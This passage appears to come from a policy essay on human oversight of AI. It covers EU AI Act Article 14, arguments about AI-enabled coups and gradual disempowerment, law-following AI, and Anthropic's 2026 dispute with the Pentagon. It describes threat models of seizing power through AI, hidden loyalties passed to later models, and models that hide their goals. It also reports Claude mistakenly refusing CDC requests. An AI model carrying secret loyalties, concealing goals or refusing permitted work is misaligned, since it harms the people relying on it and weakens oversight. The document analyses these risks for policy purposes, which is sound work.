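None of this requires a person to approve each decision in advance. A system at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which acts unless someone objects, could comply if the objector had a real chance to step in. Remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd, is subject to a stricter two-person rule. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it.

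The two-person requirement does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because those bodies are the most likely to use the technology and to detain someone because of a false match. Requiring two people to check a match separately also gives less protection than it might. Two officers who compare the same blurred photograph with the same lookalike can easily make the same mistake, unless one of them checks something else, such as where the person was that day.

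Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. That year's amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed this to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products that already need safety approval. As of December 2026, there is therefore no record of how well Article 14 works.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules like this can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, others stressed that officials could depart from its advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

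His argument has two steps. The first is that people can't do what these policies assume they can. They defer to software when it is wrong and override it when it is right, and explanations of its output don't reliably help. In experiments he ran with Yiling Chen on bail and lending decisions, participants couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

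Second, ineffective oversight does harm. An agency that could not otherwise justify a faulty system can defend it by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame, while the people who bought and built the system escape it.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it, rather than let the software run alone. The agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the oversight it proposes. The public could then review the case and reject it. If a system makes serious errors that people can't catch, the agency shouldn't use it.

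There is good evidence against the first step in at least one setting. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. These staff had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, whereas Green and Chen's participants had only a short profile of a stranger.

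Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other reasons, including giving people someone who is accountable to them, treating them with dignity and slowing a process down. They agree with Green that lawmakers too often add a human without saying what the human is for. An official who can't make a benefit system more accurate might still be worth having if she can halt repayment of a disputed debt while someone looks into it.

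Newer evidence mostly supports Green. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found them as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair. Anthropic's testers did even worse at their task. But unlike Green, Anthropic concludes from people's weakness that another machine should do the checking. Its experiment is the kind of evidence Green wants organisations to produce, except that the seller produced it and no public body had to approve the change.

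### A person present, or a person able to stop something

A law can require a person to be present without giving that person any means of stopping a bad decision. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. Comparing the rules shows how much they leave out.

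| Rule | People required | Time | Information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare ban on "solely" automated decisions | One | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Article 14, general rule | At least one | No minimum | The system's limits and how to read its output | Can override or halt it |
| Article 14, biometric matches | Two | No minimum | Enough to verify the match separately | Nothing happens until both confirm |

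The bare ban is the easiest rule to satisfy with a nominal check, because an organisation can hire someone just to click "approve". Courts can make this harder. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a lender's employee at the end of the process therefore doesn't automatically take the decision outside the law.

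None of the three rows includes a time requirement. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in seven seconds per case, but an organisation would find out whether it had complied only after a dispute. The American market access rule avoided this problem by requiring automatic limits instead of relying on people to pay attention.

Reviewers may approve a dangerous action even when they have the time, information and power to stop it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, though they could read all of it and refuse it with a click. They had seen dozens of harmless prompts and had little reason to expect a bad one. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, had fewer cases and knew that each could involve a child in danger.

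A useful rule might therefore limit how many approvals one person handles. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At two minutes each, 200 would take six hours and 40 minutes, so a company required to allow that much time would soon stop asking for approval of trivial actions. If ten of the 200 actions were irreversible and only those needed approval, reviewing them would take 20 minutes. Somebody would have to choose beforehand which kinds of action need approval, and would miss some, though almost anyone would include deleting a live environment.

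## Who could say no if the middle of a government or army were AI?

Article 14 would not help much if a government set out to break the law. It doesn't apply to armies, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). When rulers have tried to seize power illegally, the last check has often been the people they needed to carry out their orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that check.

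### The argument about coups

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can seize or keep power alone. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to help.
2. Advanced AI could do those people's jobs, including the physical ones once robots are good enough.
3. Someone could make that AI loyal to one person or a small group, whereas a leader has to earn people's loyalty and keep it.
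4. A leader with such a workforce could therefore seize power without winning many supporters, and strikes or civil disobedience afterwards might achieve little.

The third premise could come true openly. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the president insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

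The head of an AI company might also secretly order the company's AI workers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to later ones until a version reached the army. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their goals until they can act on them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that a few people might get exclusive access to the most capable AI systems. Those people could use the systems to plan a coup, or to hack an army's robots instead of commanding them.

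### Disempowerment without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry without assuming that anyone is plotting. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need people's work. That need is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

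For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms therefore mostly sell to people who earn wages, and governments mostly tax people who work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

This outcome can happen without anyone intending it. Each firm or ministry replaces staff because its rivals are doing so, and those that hold out fall behind. Workers stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which makes the next replacement easier. Companies that grow rich from AI then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI. Kulveit and colleagues believe nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this.

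Earlier cases support one part of the theory, that a system can end up running without a working check even though nobody decided it should, as the Taum Sauk reservoir did. The prediction about whole states is much less secure. Labour's share of income survived a century of automation, though Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and AI could take over nearly all mental work. Norway's government grew rich from oil and kept representing its citizens, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Citizens would also still have votes when they were no longer needed as workers. For the theory to hold, something would have to make those votes matter less, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI would give states unprecedented influence over how people think and behave.

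The two risks need different remedies. An AI that refused illegal orders could stop a coup, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment, because every step might be legal.

### How strong are the premises?

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Officers and soldiers who stalled helped defeat South Korea's martial law in 2024, but officials have often obeyed. Robodebt, for example, continued despite objections from its own staff. A plotter also doesn't need everyone to cooperate. Forethought's report notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

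Suppose a plotter needs five of an army's 20 battalions, and each commander independently has a 30% chance of obeying him. He would get at least five about 76% of the time, even though most commanders would refuse. If copies of one AI model ran all 20 battalions and always acted alike, with the same 30% chance of obeying, he would succeed only 30% of the time. But when he succeeded, he would have the whole army, with no battalion left to oppose him. Retraining the model could also change that 30% chance for every battalion at once, and a plotter has no comparable way to change 20 human commanders.

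AI and robots probably won't fully replace people for a long time, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that it won't happen overnight. They assume AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development and military planning, and robots that can do a soldier's job. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1, but cheap robots wouldn't help a plotter unless they could storm and hold a building.

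A ruler only has to replace the people whose refusal would stop him, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Colonel Kim was able to delay the helicopters because flights over Seoul needed his command's approval. Ordinary software that cleared military flights automatically would have removed that check in 2024. But soldiers at the Assembly and the election commission stalled too, and ordinary software could not have replaced them.

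The third premise is true as a claim about what is possible. Forethought's report concedes that AI won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and expects pressure to make government systems follow the law. AI might be bound to the law more firmly than people are. In tests, the best models now refuse clearly dangerous or dishonest orders more reliably than people have in comparable tests, and a model has no career or family for a ruler to threaten. If every military system reliably refused to attack a parliament, a coup would be harder than it is today.

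The same training methods could produce either kind of AI, so the danger depends on who controls the training and whether anyone else can check the result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this checking with nuclear inspections. Inspectors enforcing one treaty distinguished a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons each gave off. No measurement of an AI model shows as clearly what it will do.

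If AI did fill the middle of a government or army, the power to refuse could sit in at least four places.

| Who holds the veto | Who could remove it | Would outsiders notice? | Is it democratically legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whoever trains it, or a customer who switches to another | Perhaps not, if the change is in training | More so if it follows enacted law than a company's values |
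| The developer | The customer or the government | Yes if the contract changes, but not if the customer quietly breaks it | Weakly, since nobody elected the company |
| Several suppliers | The buyer, by accepting a yes from any one of them | Probably not | More so if a legislature requires it |
| People in chosen posts | A ruler who replaces them, or a legislature that abolishes the posts | Usually, unless the check has become nominal | Yes, if the law creates the posts |

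### A model that refuses

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", agents that refuse illegal orders even when obeying would benefit the person they work for. They call agents that would obey such orders "AI henchmen". As Hernandez Delgado explains, they doubt that suing afterwards would be enough, because violations can be hard to detect and legal immunities protect some of those responsible. They would therefore require high-risk agents, particularly those working for governments, to pass a law-following test before deployment.

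They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them a person's rights. Hernandez Delgado finds a precedent in Spain, where investment funds aren't legal persons but can still be sued or fined, and need a regulator's permission to operate. An AI agent could similarly have its own pool of money for paying fines. The threat of fines might deter a company, but someone about to take over the state has little reason to fear being fined by it.

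The proposal has a democratic advantage because elected legislatures make many of the laws an agent would follow. But laws can be out of date or biased. An agent that follows only their wording may find loopholes, and following their purpose instead requires the moral judgement the proposal was meant to avoid. Hernandez Delgado also argues that nobody has shown it is easier to train a model to obey the law than to have good values.

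The law is also likely to be in dispute during a coup. South Korea's constitution lets presidents declare martial law, so an agent asked to clear the helicopters would have had to work out within minutes that this declaration was invalid. The missing signatures were one clue, but forged signatures could fool an agent that judged legality from documents. If the agent had to defer to the government's lawyers, they would hold the veto.

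In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic is trying to deliberately build into its AI a veto that people had incidentally, because seizing power required their cooperation.

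Claude can't stop Anthropic, the company that trains it, from removing this veto. Anthropic could rewrite the constitution, which outsiders could see by comparing versions, or train a model differently, which they might not notice. When Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, it said that the document covered its general-access models and that some specialised models didn't fully fit it. Armies are among the customers most likely to want specialised models.

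Under the "many hands" passage, Claude also has to judge what is legitimate, using guidance written by Anthropic, a private company. The source of that guidance matters less when an order is plainly illegal, since any citizen may refuse to join a coup, than when a government does something lawful that Anthropic considers dangerous. The company and the Pentagon came into conflict over the second kind of case.

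### A developer that refuses

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and later used versions built for them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the terms of use for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law.

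Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Claude was then the only AI model the military used for its most sensitive work. Hegseth said he wouldn't let any company dictate how the Pentagon made operational decisions. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or compel it to provide Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

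Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military fights within the law, and that a company that adds its own limits takes over part of that decision without a mandate. Commanders also need to know that their software will work in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told him that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the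 use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. It regarded its limits as a judgement about what its product could safely do, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also argued that the supply-chain label punished it for its public statements about AI safety.

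Anthropic had less power than the word "veto" suggests. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company also couldn't see what users asked Claude to do. Its limits were promises in a contract, so the Pentagon could have broken them without Anthropic knowing. A rule requiring the Pentagon to phone Anthropic for exceptions would have been closer to a real veto, though the Pentagon could have skipped the call too. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage limits.

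The courts have disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a separate designation under another law. The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The one in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the other covers manipulation by "any person". Constantin writes that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law was also aimed at hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

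The judges also read the facts differently. The appeals court thought a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

The appeals court also counted Claude's built-in restrictions as support for the Pentagon's decision, noting that they had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. In an incident the government raised in the California case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Mistaken refusals like these make it easier for a government to justify getting rid of a model that can refuse.

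On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said on 20 November that the court would probably agree. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

Winning both cases would not restore Anthropic's limits, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to its chief technology officer. In June a presidential memorandum directed agencies to ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system the military depends on without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The military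 has good reason for this rule, since a supplier that could switch off its software in wartime would be dangerous. But the rule also prevents a developer from withdrawing a model that a government has begun to use illegally.

Anthropic lost most of its influence over the Pentagon's classified work within about seven months of refusing, much as Fleet Street's print unions lost theirs after using it openly. This loss was public from the start, unlike most of those in banks and plants. Congress could put the same two limits into law, which would answer Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives".

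### Several suppliers

Forethought's report recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Using several suppliers is a good defence against secret loyalties, because a dishonest chief executive could corrupt only one company's models, and the others might resist or raise the alarm.

The protection against a ruler's open orders depends on how the army combines the models. Suppose it uses three, each with an independent 20% chance of carrying out an illegal order. If all three must agree, the order goes through less than 1% of the time. If the ruler can send it to each in turn until one accepts, it goes through about 49% of the time, more than twice as often as with a single model. Sah and Stiglitz call the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy. Models from different companies also make some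 of the same mistakes, so three of them would give less protection than three independent ones.

The June memorandum calls for AI "from multiple vendors", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Having several vendors makes the military less dependent on any one company, but it also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that they would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

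The government can also make its AI suppliers more alike. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that the June memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy. Suppliers that want to keep their contracts therefore have a reason to avoid the kind of refusal that would make them a useful check.

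A legislature could require the safer arrangement, for example by requiring approval from two models from different companies before any use of force inside the country. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the army was complying, because how it routes orders between models would probably be secret, but inspectors with security clearance could check.

### People in chosen posts

A government could also automate most mid-level posts and keep people in the few where a refusal would matter most. The Seoul case suggests some of these, such as the posts that approve military flights over the capital or release weapons for use at home. An automated army would also need people in charge of retraining its models, because anyone who can retrain them can change what all of them will refuse. Each retraining could require approval from two people, one answerable to the government and the other to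 the legislature.

NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* reports that the June memorandum holds commanders and agency heads responsible for using AI lawfully. That gives a commander a reason to refuse an illegal order, but refusing has no effect if the system will carry out the order without him. For his refusal to stop the order, the software would have to be unable to act until he approved, and he would need enough time and information to judge the order.

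Posts created by law have the best claim to democratic legitimacy, because the people in them answer to courts and legislatures. They are also easy to fill with allies, since a government with ten such posts would have to replace only ten people. The public would probably hear about a sudden purge, but might not notice if loyalists gradually took over the posts as people retired.

Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to gradually eliminate these posts, because each one slows the army down. America's two-person rule for launching nuclear missiles is a partial counterexample, since it has lasted for decades in a system built for speed. But the rule stops officers from acting without the president, so presidents have good reason to keep it. They would not have the same reason to keep posts whose holders could stop a president, and Congress has not adopted Betts and Waxman's proposal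 to create such a check on nuclear first strikes.
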